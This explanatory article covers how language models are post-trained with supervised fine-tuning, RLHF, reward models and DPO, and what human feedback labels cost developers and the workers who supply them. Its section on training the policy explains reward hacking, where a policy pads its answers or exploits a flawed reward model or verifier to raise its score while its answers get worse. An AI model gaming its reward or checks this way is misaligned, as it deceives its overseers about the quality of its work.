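# Human feedback and self-improvement in training language models: what each costs and where the feedback comes from

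## How models learn from examples and ratings, and who supplies them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). In post-training, developers turn the network into an assistant such as ChatGPT by giving it good answers to imitate, collecting ratings of its own answers, or checking those answers automatically. Paid workers wrote most of the examples and gave most of the ratings used to train the early assistants. This work is slow and expensive, and developers now give much of it to other models, sometimes to the model they are training.

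### What pretraining leaves undone

Write $s_1, \ldots, s_k$ for the tokens of a text and $\theta$ for the network's parameters. The network gives the whole text a probability by multiplying its predictions for one token after another, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write as

$$p_\theta(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}),$$

where $s_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $t$. Pretraining lowers the average of $-\log p_\theta(s)$ over the training texts. A network that does well on this measure continues a text the way texts of that sort usually continue, and on the web a question often comes with more questions. Lambert (2026), in a book also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", to which a pretrained model might add the same question about Germany and then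 Italy. The book also prints a longer specimen from Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version named George W. Bush and then ran on through Florida's governor, a gambling law and a note on the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the name and the dates of office and stopped.

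The pretrained model had the right name too, so what it lacked was a sense of when and how to give it. Lambert argues on these lines that post-training mostly draws out ability that pretraining has already put there, and points to a small Allen Institute model, OLMoE, whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its makers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. (He thinks the argument weaker for the newest models, on which developers spend far more post-training compute.)

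In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) post-trained OpenAI's GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT, using a three-step method that became standard. Their labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Supervised fine-tuning

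The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The network goes on predicting tokens, but now on a chosen set of prompts, each with a good answer attached. In post-training the usual name for the model under training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$: a rule that gives every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

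Here $D$ is the set of examples, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example answer, and $|y|$ is the answer's length. If the policy gives a token of the example a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds 0.11. The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens because trainers want the model to learn to answer questions, not write them.

InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Meta reports in *Llama 2* (2023) that it set aside millions of ready-made examples from third parties, found that a much smaller set from its own hired annotators worked better, and stopped collecting them at 27,540 examples.

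Developers go beyond supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for several reasons. Good written answers are expensive. Liu and colleagues add that for qualities such as tone, safety or creativity, no single answer is correct, so there is no obvious text to imitate. In SFT, the model also sees only answers to copy, never ones to avoid. Meta's team compared human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's in 180 examples and found that the model's were often as good, so they moved their annotators from writing answers to comparing them.

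### From preference labels to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons. The developer samples two answers to the same prompt from the fine-tuned policy and asks a person which is better. That choice is recorded as a preference label. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a rater compared two models' answers to a question about the president of South Africa. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater chose it. The label does not record whether the rater cared about the fact or the caution. Lambert notes that a label can be useful even when both answers are wrong, since it marks only which is better.

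Labels are also noisy. OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank four to nine answers at a time to get more comparisons from each reading, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Meta's annotators compared two answers at a time, rated how much better one was, and produced about 1.4 million comparisons.

Nobody can sit beside the model during training and compare millions of further answers, so the developer fits a stand-in. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that puts out a single number, the score $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own parameters. To get from choices to scores, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It takes the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ to depend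 only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(d)\big], \qquad d = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l),$$

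with $y_w$ for the answer the person chose, $y_l$ for the other, and $D$ now a set of preference labels.

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose A about 82% of the time. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is $-\log 0.82 \approx 0.20$ and training barely changes the scores. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is about 1.70, and training pushes the scores together more than four times as strongly. If 70 of 100 labellers choose A, the average loss at a difference of 1.5 is 0.65. The loss would be lowest, at 0.61, with a difference of $\log(70/30) \approx 0.85$, so the 82% prediction was too high and training narrows the gap. Adding 10 to both scores would change none of these figures, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers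 to the same prompt.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had trained them 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. That is about as well as one labeller predicts another. Accuracy also depends on how clearly annotators prefer one answer. Meta's helpfulness model picked the answer annotators preferred in 80.7% of the pairs where they had called one significantly better, but in only 54.7% of the pairs where they saw hardly any difference, which is close to chance.

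### Training the policy, and holding it back

In the last step the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. No person takes part. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation and a policy that chases its score will sooner or later find the places where the approximation is bad. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use, the objective is

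$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model as it stood after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from it. The divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the training objective penalizes this divergence.

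In the earlier example with two answers, the trained policy's preference for A depends strongly on $\beta$. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the starting policy gives each half the time. The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives A 82% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it gives A 95% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, it gives B only about once in three million attempts. If the reward model had swapped the two scores, the policy would favor the worse answer just as strongly.

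This failure is called reward hacking. The policy exploits a weakness in the reward, so its score rises while its answers get worse. In a standard example, people often prefer fuller answers, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. A policy trained with that reward model can then raise its score by padding its answers.

Most early systems optimized the objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Meta's team also used a simpler method, rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the policy trains on it as in SFT. Either method can make the policy worse at other tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. InstructGPT scored worse than GPT-3 on some tests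 of reading comprehension and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining updates into the PPO stage.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF keeps several networks in memory and makes the policy generate text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round both, starting from the exact solution just used. Written out in full it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

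where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But let $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ be the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability, that is, its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, and let $\rho^*$ be the same factor for the exact solution. One can then turn the equation round and read the reward off the policy:

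$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \rho^*(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy itself, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

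At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for each pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss for that pair falls to about 0.63. Training doesn't require the policy to generate text, and it uses no separate reward model.

In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better, and it made preference training affordable for groups that could not have run the full pipeline. One weakness, which bears on the cost of labels, is that the pairs in $D$ are fixed and often come from an older version of the model or from a different model. Lambert gives this as one main reason methods that generate fresh answers during training can still beat DPO. DPO also saves only on computing, because it needs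 the same preference labels as RLHF.

### Why the methods need people

Lambert says the basic reason for collecting people's preferences is that developers cannot write a loss function for what people want from an answer, so they use people's choices as a proxy. In many uses of machine learning, a program can compute what the developer wants, such as the score in a game, but no one has a formula for a helpful explanation or a tactful refusal.

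The second argument for preference labels is that judging takes less skill than writing. Most people can tell which of two summaries is clearer without being able to write the clearer one. Lambert, Rafailov and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all rely on some version of this argument, and Meta's 180 examples fit it, since by then the annotators could no longer reliably write better answers than the model. But a person who cannot follow a proof cannot say which of two proofs is sound, and even careful labellers disagree on pairs of nearly equal quality. Who does the judging also matters. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

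### Why labels go stale

Developers may need to buy preference labels more than once, because a reward model learns from answers written by one version of the policy, and training then changes the policy. *Llama 2* describes how Meta's team handled this. Annotations arrived in weekly batches, and each batch improved the reward model, which in turn improved the chat model. The improved chat model then wrote answers unlike those the reward model had been trained on, and a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on such answers. The team therefore gathered new labels on the latest model's output before each new round of tuning, through five successive versions.

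Labels on answers from the current model are called on-policy. Lambert observes that developers use the term loosely, for answers from the current family of models, while a specialist in reinforcement learning would reserve it for answers from the latest version. Written examples for SFT stay useful much longer, because the model only has to imitate them and they don't rate its latest answers.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more labels on the starting policy's answers will not help once the policy has changed. Let $\phi^\circ$ be the best possible reward-model parameters for answers from the starting policy, and $\phi^*$ the best for answers from the current one. On the current policy's answers, $\phi^\circ$ can do no better than $\phi^*$, and in general it does worse. More labels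 on the starting policy's answers bring the reward model closer to $\phi^\circ$ rather than $\phi^*$. The argument assumes that no setting of the parameters reproduces human judgment exactly. Such a setting would be right for every policy, but nobody expects a reward model to match human judgment that well.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models on unfamiliar material and found that unfamiliar answers reduced their accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. This matters because a policy's answers change as it trains.

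Ackermann and colleagues also offer a partial remedy that needs no new labels. They refit the reward model on the old pairs, giving each pair the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The pair gets a weight of four if the current policy is twice as likely as the starting one to write each of the two answers, and a weight of one quarter if it is half as likely. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, this reweighting beat both standard PPO and DPO. But the method's proven guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest weight, and weights grow as the policy drifts. The old pairs will also contain few answers in any style that the starting policy almost never produced, and reweighting can't supply the missing judgments. It probably delays the next purchase of labels more than it replaces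 it.

Other fixes have similar limits. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that averaging several reward models makes reward hacking harder but does not fully prevent it, and describes a wider move towards retraining the reward model repeatedly. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also gives theoretical support for collecting labels on outputs close to the current policy's, though it gives no rule for how many to buy. Preference labels are therefore a recurring cost, and a cheaper source saves money in every round.

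### Where else feedback can come from

One alternative is a stronger model, which can write answers for a weaker model to imitate. This is called distillation. Meta trained the smaller Llama 2 chat models on answers from the largest. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the weaker model writes the answer, and each token is scored by how much likelier it is under the stronger model than under the weaker one. A stronger model can also act as an LLM judge, choosing between two answers as a human labeller would. Reinforcement learning on such labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lambert estimates that an AI label costs less than a cent, while a human one costs a dollar or more. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. Noise averages out over many labels, but the model being trained learns a judge's consistent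 mistakes.

A verifiable reward comes from a program instead of a judge. The program might check whether the final number in a solution matches the answer key, or whether a piece of code runs and passes its tests. It can also check some matters of style, such as whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, but not whether the poem is good. Verifiable rewards are hard to dispute, but someone has to supply the problems and the answer key, and no key is possible for much of what people ask an assistant.

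The last source of feedback is the model being trained. It can generate candidate answers and rate them itself, or it can be trained on an intrinsic reward computed from its own outputs, such as its confidence or how often its attempts agree. The worry is that a model that has learned something false will give high ratings to answers that repeat the error.

Researchers call many of these arrangements self-improvement, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest current definition. It requires autonomy, meaning that the loop runs without continuing human annotation or correction, and continuity, meaning that each round builds on the results of the last. Teacher models, reward models and automatic checkers may all take part. This is a sensible definition for an engineer who wants to know how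 much staff time a system will take.

It is a poor place to draw it if the question is where the improvement comes from. Under the wide definition a small model that copies a large one every night is improving itself, although everything it gains was already in the large one and somebody paid to put it there. The strict sense is more useful here. Self-improvement then means training rounds that use the model's own outputs or judgments, with no new human labels and no feedback from a stronger model. Human examples or ratings that the method starts with are allowed and count as seed data. Automatic checks are allowed too, but they are external input, like the prompts and the seed data, and belong in the accounts. The two senses part company in both directions:

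| Training arrangement | Strict sense | Wide sense |
|---|---|---|
| People label the latest model's answers before each round | No | No |
| A stronger model labels the answers, round after round, unattended | No | Yes |
| The model judges its own answers, round after round, unattended | Yes | Yes |
| The model trains repeatedly on those of its answers that pass an automatic check | Yes, with the check as external input | Yes |
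| The model trains once on its own answers and stops | Yes | No |

In on-policy self-distillation, which Lambert describes, a single model acts as both teacher and student. It receives a hint or a correct solution with the question when it acts as teacher, but only the question when it acts as student. The method can pass the strict test because it involves no stronger model, but it still needs a source for the hint or solution. When the software company Cursor used a version of this method to train a coding model, the prompt for the judging step contained a list of common bugs.

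## What developers pay for human labels

Developers rarely publish what they pay for human labels. Lambert counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of RLHF, and in 2026 he knew of no open model released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders have to rely on buyers' recollections, press reports on the companies that sell labels, and job advertisements. Developers also get some labels free from users. A chat application may show a user two answers and ask which is better, or put a thumbs-up button under a single answer.

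### One purchase

In Lambert's account, a buyer typically starts by finding a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators and delivers their labels. Good vendors have more customers than they can serve, so they favor those with large budgets or famous names, and a new team may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer. Some delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and others advertised customers they had never worked for. Contracts often forbid the buyer to release the data, which is one reason so little is public.

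Buyer and vendor then agree on a schedule and a long document of instructions, which sets out priorities and explains how to handle awkward cases. OpenAI published the instructions it used for InstructGPT. Vendors assign their workers weeks or months ahead, and buyers must book mathematics or coding work weeks in advance, so a team whose model isn't ready can't simply postpone the labeling.

Labels arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer uses the first batches for calibration, inspecting the labels and correcting the instructions, and expects to discard a good part of them. By the fourth or fifth week, the new labels should be visibly improving the model. If they are not, the team continues to receive comparisons between answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert estimates that a small contract of this kind costs roughly $500,000. If the six batches are equal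 in size and the buyer discards half of each of the first two, it pays for six batches and keeps the equivalent of five, so each usable label costs 20% more than the contract's price per label.

The $500,000 also excludes the cost of the buyer's own staff, who must have the training code, the evaluations and a plan for using the data ready before the first batch arrives. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that were never used in a final model, and says few organisations have the people to make full use of such data. Many newcomers use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead of buying human labels. The work of managing a purchase may deter them as much as the price.

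### What the vendors take in

The best-documented vendor is Mercor, a San Francisco company that began in 2023 with a recruiting tool. Its most-quoted revenue figure is $614 million gross for the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make foundation models. The Information's reporters saw these figures in financial documents and published them in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* on July 21, 2026. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers.

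*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese summary by a writer with the pen name 茄子, gives the growth as 70% year on year, but the original compares six months of 2026 with the whole of 2025, which puts 2025 at about $360 million. The summary also reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, and that its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. That would mean about $410 million of the $614 million went to contractors.

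A much larger figure comes from Sacra, a research firm, which estimates that Mercor reached $3 billion in annualised gross revenue at the end of October 2026. That is a yearly rate projected from recent sales, and Mercor has not yet taken in $3 billion in any year. Contractor pay gives a rough check on the rate for the summer. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article by Lora Kelley, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If contractors get two thirds of revenue, Mercor's revenue is about $2.2 billion a year. That is close to the $2 billion annualised figure that 茄子 gives for June, but all these figures originate with Mercor.

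Not all of Mercor's revenue pays for labels, either. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, chief executive Brendan Foody (2026) announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He says the company also sells evaluations, which measure a model without necessarily training it, and works for ordinary companies as well as AI laboratories. The 91% of revenue from model developers is therefore an upper limit on what they paid Mercor for training data.

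Two older vendors were larger in 2024. The feature *Feeding the machine* puts Surge AI's revenue that year at more than $1 billion and Scale AI's at $870 million. The Scale figure originally came from Bloomberg. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 硅星人Pro, gives about $1.2 billion for Surge, citing a 2025 Forbes interview with its founder, Edwin Chen. Valuations are a much poorer guide to spending than revenue. Osawa's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a Chinese vendor valued at $1 billion on $30 million in orders.

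### How much Chinese developers buy abroad

Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk dates the story to August 5, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), two entrepreneurs gave Forbes the number and said they had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter adds that the entrepreneurs were in the data-labelling business themselves and that the executives were estimating the size of the market, so the figure does not come from accounts.

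Known sales by individual vendors account for only a small part of the total. The newsletter reports that Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories, and that a smaller vendor, AfterQuery, has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. At a rate of $2 billion a year, Mercor's 2% is about $40 million, which brings the two vendors' combined sales to about $90 million, or just under a fifth of the Forbes figure. Other sellers may supply the rest. EconoTimes relays a ChinaTalk investigation that connected nine vendors, including Surge, with work for Chinese laboratories, though the evidence varied from one company to the next.

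Accounts also conflict on which Chinese developers buy data. *Lambert: Notes from inside China's AI labs* (2026), a summary of an essay Nathan Lambert wrote after visiting several Chinese labs in May, lists a tendency to build reinforcement-learning data in-house among the ways they differ from Western labs. A data seller told the Chinese publication 硅星人Pro that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rarely buys from outside. But the research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Moonshot bought training material from Surge, and that this material did much to improve one of Moonshot's models. 硅星人Pro also reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all bought more from outside in 2026, and that DeepSeek has created a job for buying data. Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, reports that Mercor will open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers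 as customers.

Developers that build their data in-house also pay for it, through researchers' salaries. These salaries are part of the cost of alignment, but vendors' revenue doesn't include them. People close to DeepSeek told the same publication that nine tenths of the lab's researchers work on data. At some other Chinese laboratories, researchers label data while they wait for their turn on the computing cluster.

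### From choosing answers to writing tasks

The work developers buy has changed along with the market, as 硅星人Pro describes with help from Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor. In the days of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, workers sorted spam and marked stop signs in photographs for self-driving cars. Later, for RLHF, workers chose between two answers. Mercor now recruits people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard, and medallists from mathematical olympiads, to write solutions and set the criteria for grading them. Lambert likewise says that, apart from preferences, developers now want human work mainly for prompts and for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

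One reason is that a preference label leaves out why the rater chose as they did, and *Feeding the machine* calls such data a crude signal. Such labels are also less useful once the answers are too good for an ordinary rater to tell apart. Another reason is that much professional skill was never written on the web. A lawyer revising a contract makes dozens of small decisions and leaves no record of most of them, so a developer who wants a model to learn them has to pay a lawyer to explain them.

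Developers now usually buy a task together with an environment in which the model can attempt it and a verifier that scores the attempt. 硅星人Pro gives the example of a manager who writes only that he wants to see someone in Shanghai next week and asks for the trip to be arranged. To make this a training task, the vendor builds a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system for an imaginary company. The model must be able to find out from old messages whom the manager means and to notice a clash in the calendar. If it sends an email, the mailbox has to change accordingly, and everything must reset before the next attempt. A program can confirm that an email went out, but the email may have gone to the wrong person or without its attachment, and whether the trip is well planned is a matter of judgment. Experts therefore break the judgment into a rubric, a list of separate conditions. Some tasks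 need forty or fifty conditions, and a few need more than a hundred.

All this raises the price of an item, which vendors base on the expert's normal earnings and the hours the work takes, plus the cost of building the environment and checking for mistakes. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which credits Bloomberg, lists recruiters' offers of $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. These are advertised rates, and few people may earn them for long. Suppose an engineer at $120 an hour spends four hours on a task and its rubric. The engineer earns $480, and a vendor that pays workers two thirds of what it charges bills $720. A rater who earns $30 an hour and spends five minutes on a comparison gets $2.50, and the same vendor bills $3.75. The task costs almost 200 times as much as the comparison,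 not counting the cost of building the environment.

Prices in China are roughly similar. Vendors there quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of how a user did a task, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost between $1.5 million and $4.4 million.

Developers accept such prices partly because they need fewer items. Some Chinese training teams believe that 10,000 to 100,000 good items are enough to make a model strong in a single field, whereas Meta collected well over a million comparisons. In a guide that EconoTimes describes, Mercor reports that its specialists wrote only 1,928 tasks and used them to post-train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from Alibaba. On a separate benchmark of 480 problems, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At $720 each, the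 tasks would have cost about $1.4 million. Mercor sells such tasks, so it had an incentive to publish a success.

Preference labels go stale as the policy changes, but a task's rubric can grade whatever the latest version of the model produces, and a program or an LLM judge can apply it thousands of times without further human labour. The human work behind the task is then easy to overlook, because people see only an automatic score during training. But once a model always succeeds at a task, it has nothing more to learn from it. Vendors told 硅星人Pro that they can hardly ever sell a customer the same material twice, so after covering one branch of law they have to deliver another.

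A high price does not guarantee quality. The same publication reports that OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding problems, and that a check of 138 of them found substantial faults in 59.4%. Those problems were used to test models, but a broken verifier would do more harm in a training task because the model would learn to satisfy it. Buyers have started to run experiments on the data they buy and to blacklist vendors whose data is poor. According to unconfirmed industry rumors, some vendors sell model-written data with an expert's endorsement. If this happens often, developers are paying the price of human judgment for some AI feedback.

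### What the workers bear

Few of the people who do this work earn close to $400 an hour. *Feeding the machine* reports that Surge's labour platform, Data Annotation Tech, pays around $30, which was more than Scale's paid. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a total of $4 million a day, or about $133 each. A lawyer on the top advertised rate would earn that in twenty minutes. Either most contractors earn far less than the advertised rates or they get only a few hours of work, and probably both.

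Much of the annotation work in China pays by the task. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), which draws on reporting by the magazine Rest of World, describes two platforms, Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert. They pay teachers, engineers, architects and writers 100 to 500 yuan for a task, which can take hours. Someone who spends three hours on a 100-yuan task makes about $5 an hour, and a slow or difficult task lowers the worker's hourly pay. The platforms also keep broad rights to reuse the work commercially without paying the worker again. More of these workers are likely to become available, because the platforms recruit in professions already under economic pressure, and in June 2026 China's National Data Administration called for more experts to take part in annotation.

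Hourly pay also doesn't account for the time between jobs. Foody puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts. If about 30,000 of them have paid work on a given day, only about one in 167 is working. Vendors need a large reserve because orders arrive at short notice and each requires a different speciality, but the people in reserve go unpaid while they wait. They can also lose work suddenly. After a security breach at Mercor in March 2026, Meta suspended its contracts with the company and had not resumed them by July.

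Workers in California are suing both Scale and Surge, claiming that the companies owe them wages and misclassified them as independent contractors when the law would count them as employees. Employers owe employees such things as overtime pay, so a ruling for the workers would move part of this cost back to the vendors and, through higher prices, to developers. Mercor, however, expects its costs to fall as a share of revenue. According to 茄子, it forecasts a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, which would leave at most 44% of revenue for contractors in 2030, compared with about two thirds now.

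The price of human labels leaves out the damage to the contractors' own professions. Many contractors are teaching a model to do the job they live on, as both The Star and Novaknown point out. Economists would call this an externality, since the whole profession bears the damage while the fee goes to whoever takes the assignment. A lawyer who refuses the work gains little if others accept it. The work is also spreading. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for online data work, and PYMNTS notes that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American jobs.

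### Labels against computing

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang, 2025) is the best-known attempt to compare spending on human labels with spending on computing. It adds up estimates of the 2024 revenue of large labelling companies, such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, and compares the total with the reported computing costs of training six leading models of that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the computing costs.

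The two sums do not cover the same things. Vendor revenue includes everything the vendors sold, whether or not it was used to train a model. Google, for example, has long been a customer of Scale, but none of the six models is Google's. Zhu and Kang say in their footnotes that the computing figure covers only the marginal cost of the final training runs. It leaves out earlier experiments and failed runs, and the cost of building data centres. Both choices raise the ratio. It would fall to one if only 32% of the vendors' revenue had paid for labels used in these six models, or if the developers' real computing bill had been 3.1 times the cost of the final runs. It would also fall to one if half of the revenue had paid for those labels and the computing bill had been just over one and a half times the cost of the final runs.

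On the human-data side, the estimate omits labels made by developers' own staff, because these don't appear in any company's revenue. Their cost could be substantial, but it is unlikely to exceed that of all the experimental computing of six developers. The estimate is good evidence that human data cost about as much as final training runs in 2024, to within a factor of a few, but it does not show that developers spent more on people than on computing.

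Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute most of the labelling growth to Mercor. The factor of 88 cannot describe total labelling costs, because Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue was only $34.6 million at the end of 2024, a year in which Scale and Surge together took in about $2 billion. The figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which a single company with very low initial revenue can distort.

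Two case studies look more exact. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, needed about $500,000 of computing and some 140,000 training samples. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, needed $360 of computing and 600 annotations. In both cases the computing cost is public and the price of the data is not, so Zhu and Kang assume $100 an item. That gives $14 million for MiniMax-M1, 28 times the computing, and $60,000 for SkyRL-SQL, 167 times. They answer the obvious objection by pointing out that data would still be the larger cost if their price were ten times too high. The ratio is simply proportional to the assumed price:

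| Assumed price per item | MiniMax-M1: data cost ÷ computing | SkyRL-SQL: data cost ÷ computing |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.28 | 1.7 |
| $10 | 2.8 | 17 |
| $100 | 28 | 167 |
| $720 (four hours of an engineer, as above) | 202 | 1,200 |

For MiniMax-M1, the two costs are equal at $3.57 an item, roughly the price of one comparison by a $30-an-hour rater. The result therefore depends on what the items were. A hundred dollars is modest for a task that a professional writes from scratch but far too much for a simple choice between answers. If the developer collected existing problems with known answers, or had a stronger model write them, the price could be close to zero. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that the $100 applies if a person did the labelling. The cases show what it would cost to replace the data with human work, not what anyone paid.

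The computing costs in these cases are also narrow in scope. The $360 covered teaching one skill to a large language model that someone else had already pretrained at great expense, and the comparison leaves that expense out.

### Paying for the pretraining text

Discussions of label costs often include a far larger estimate of a different cost, that of paying people to write all the text a model learns from. Developers take most of this text from the web for free. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a thousand words cost about $2.14 and a trillion words about $2.1 billion.

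They applied this to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. For every model, the text would have cost more than the training, usually by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The factor was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, whose training was unusually cheap. Of ten companies that train such models, eight would have owed more than a tenth of their annual revenue, and three would have owed more than all of it.

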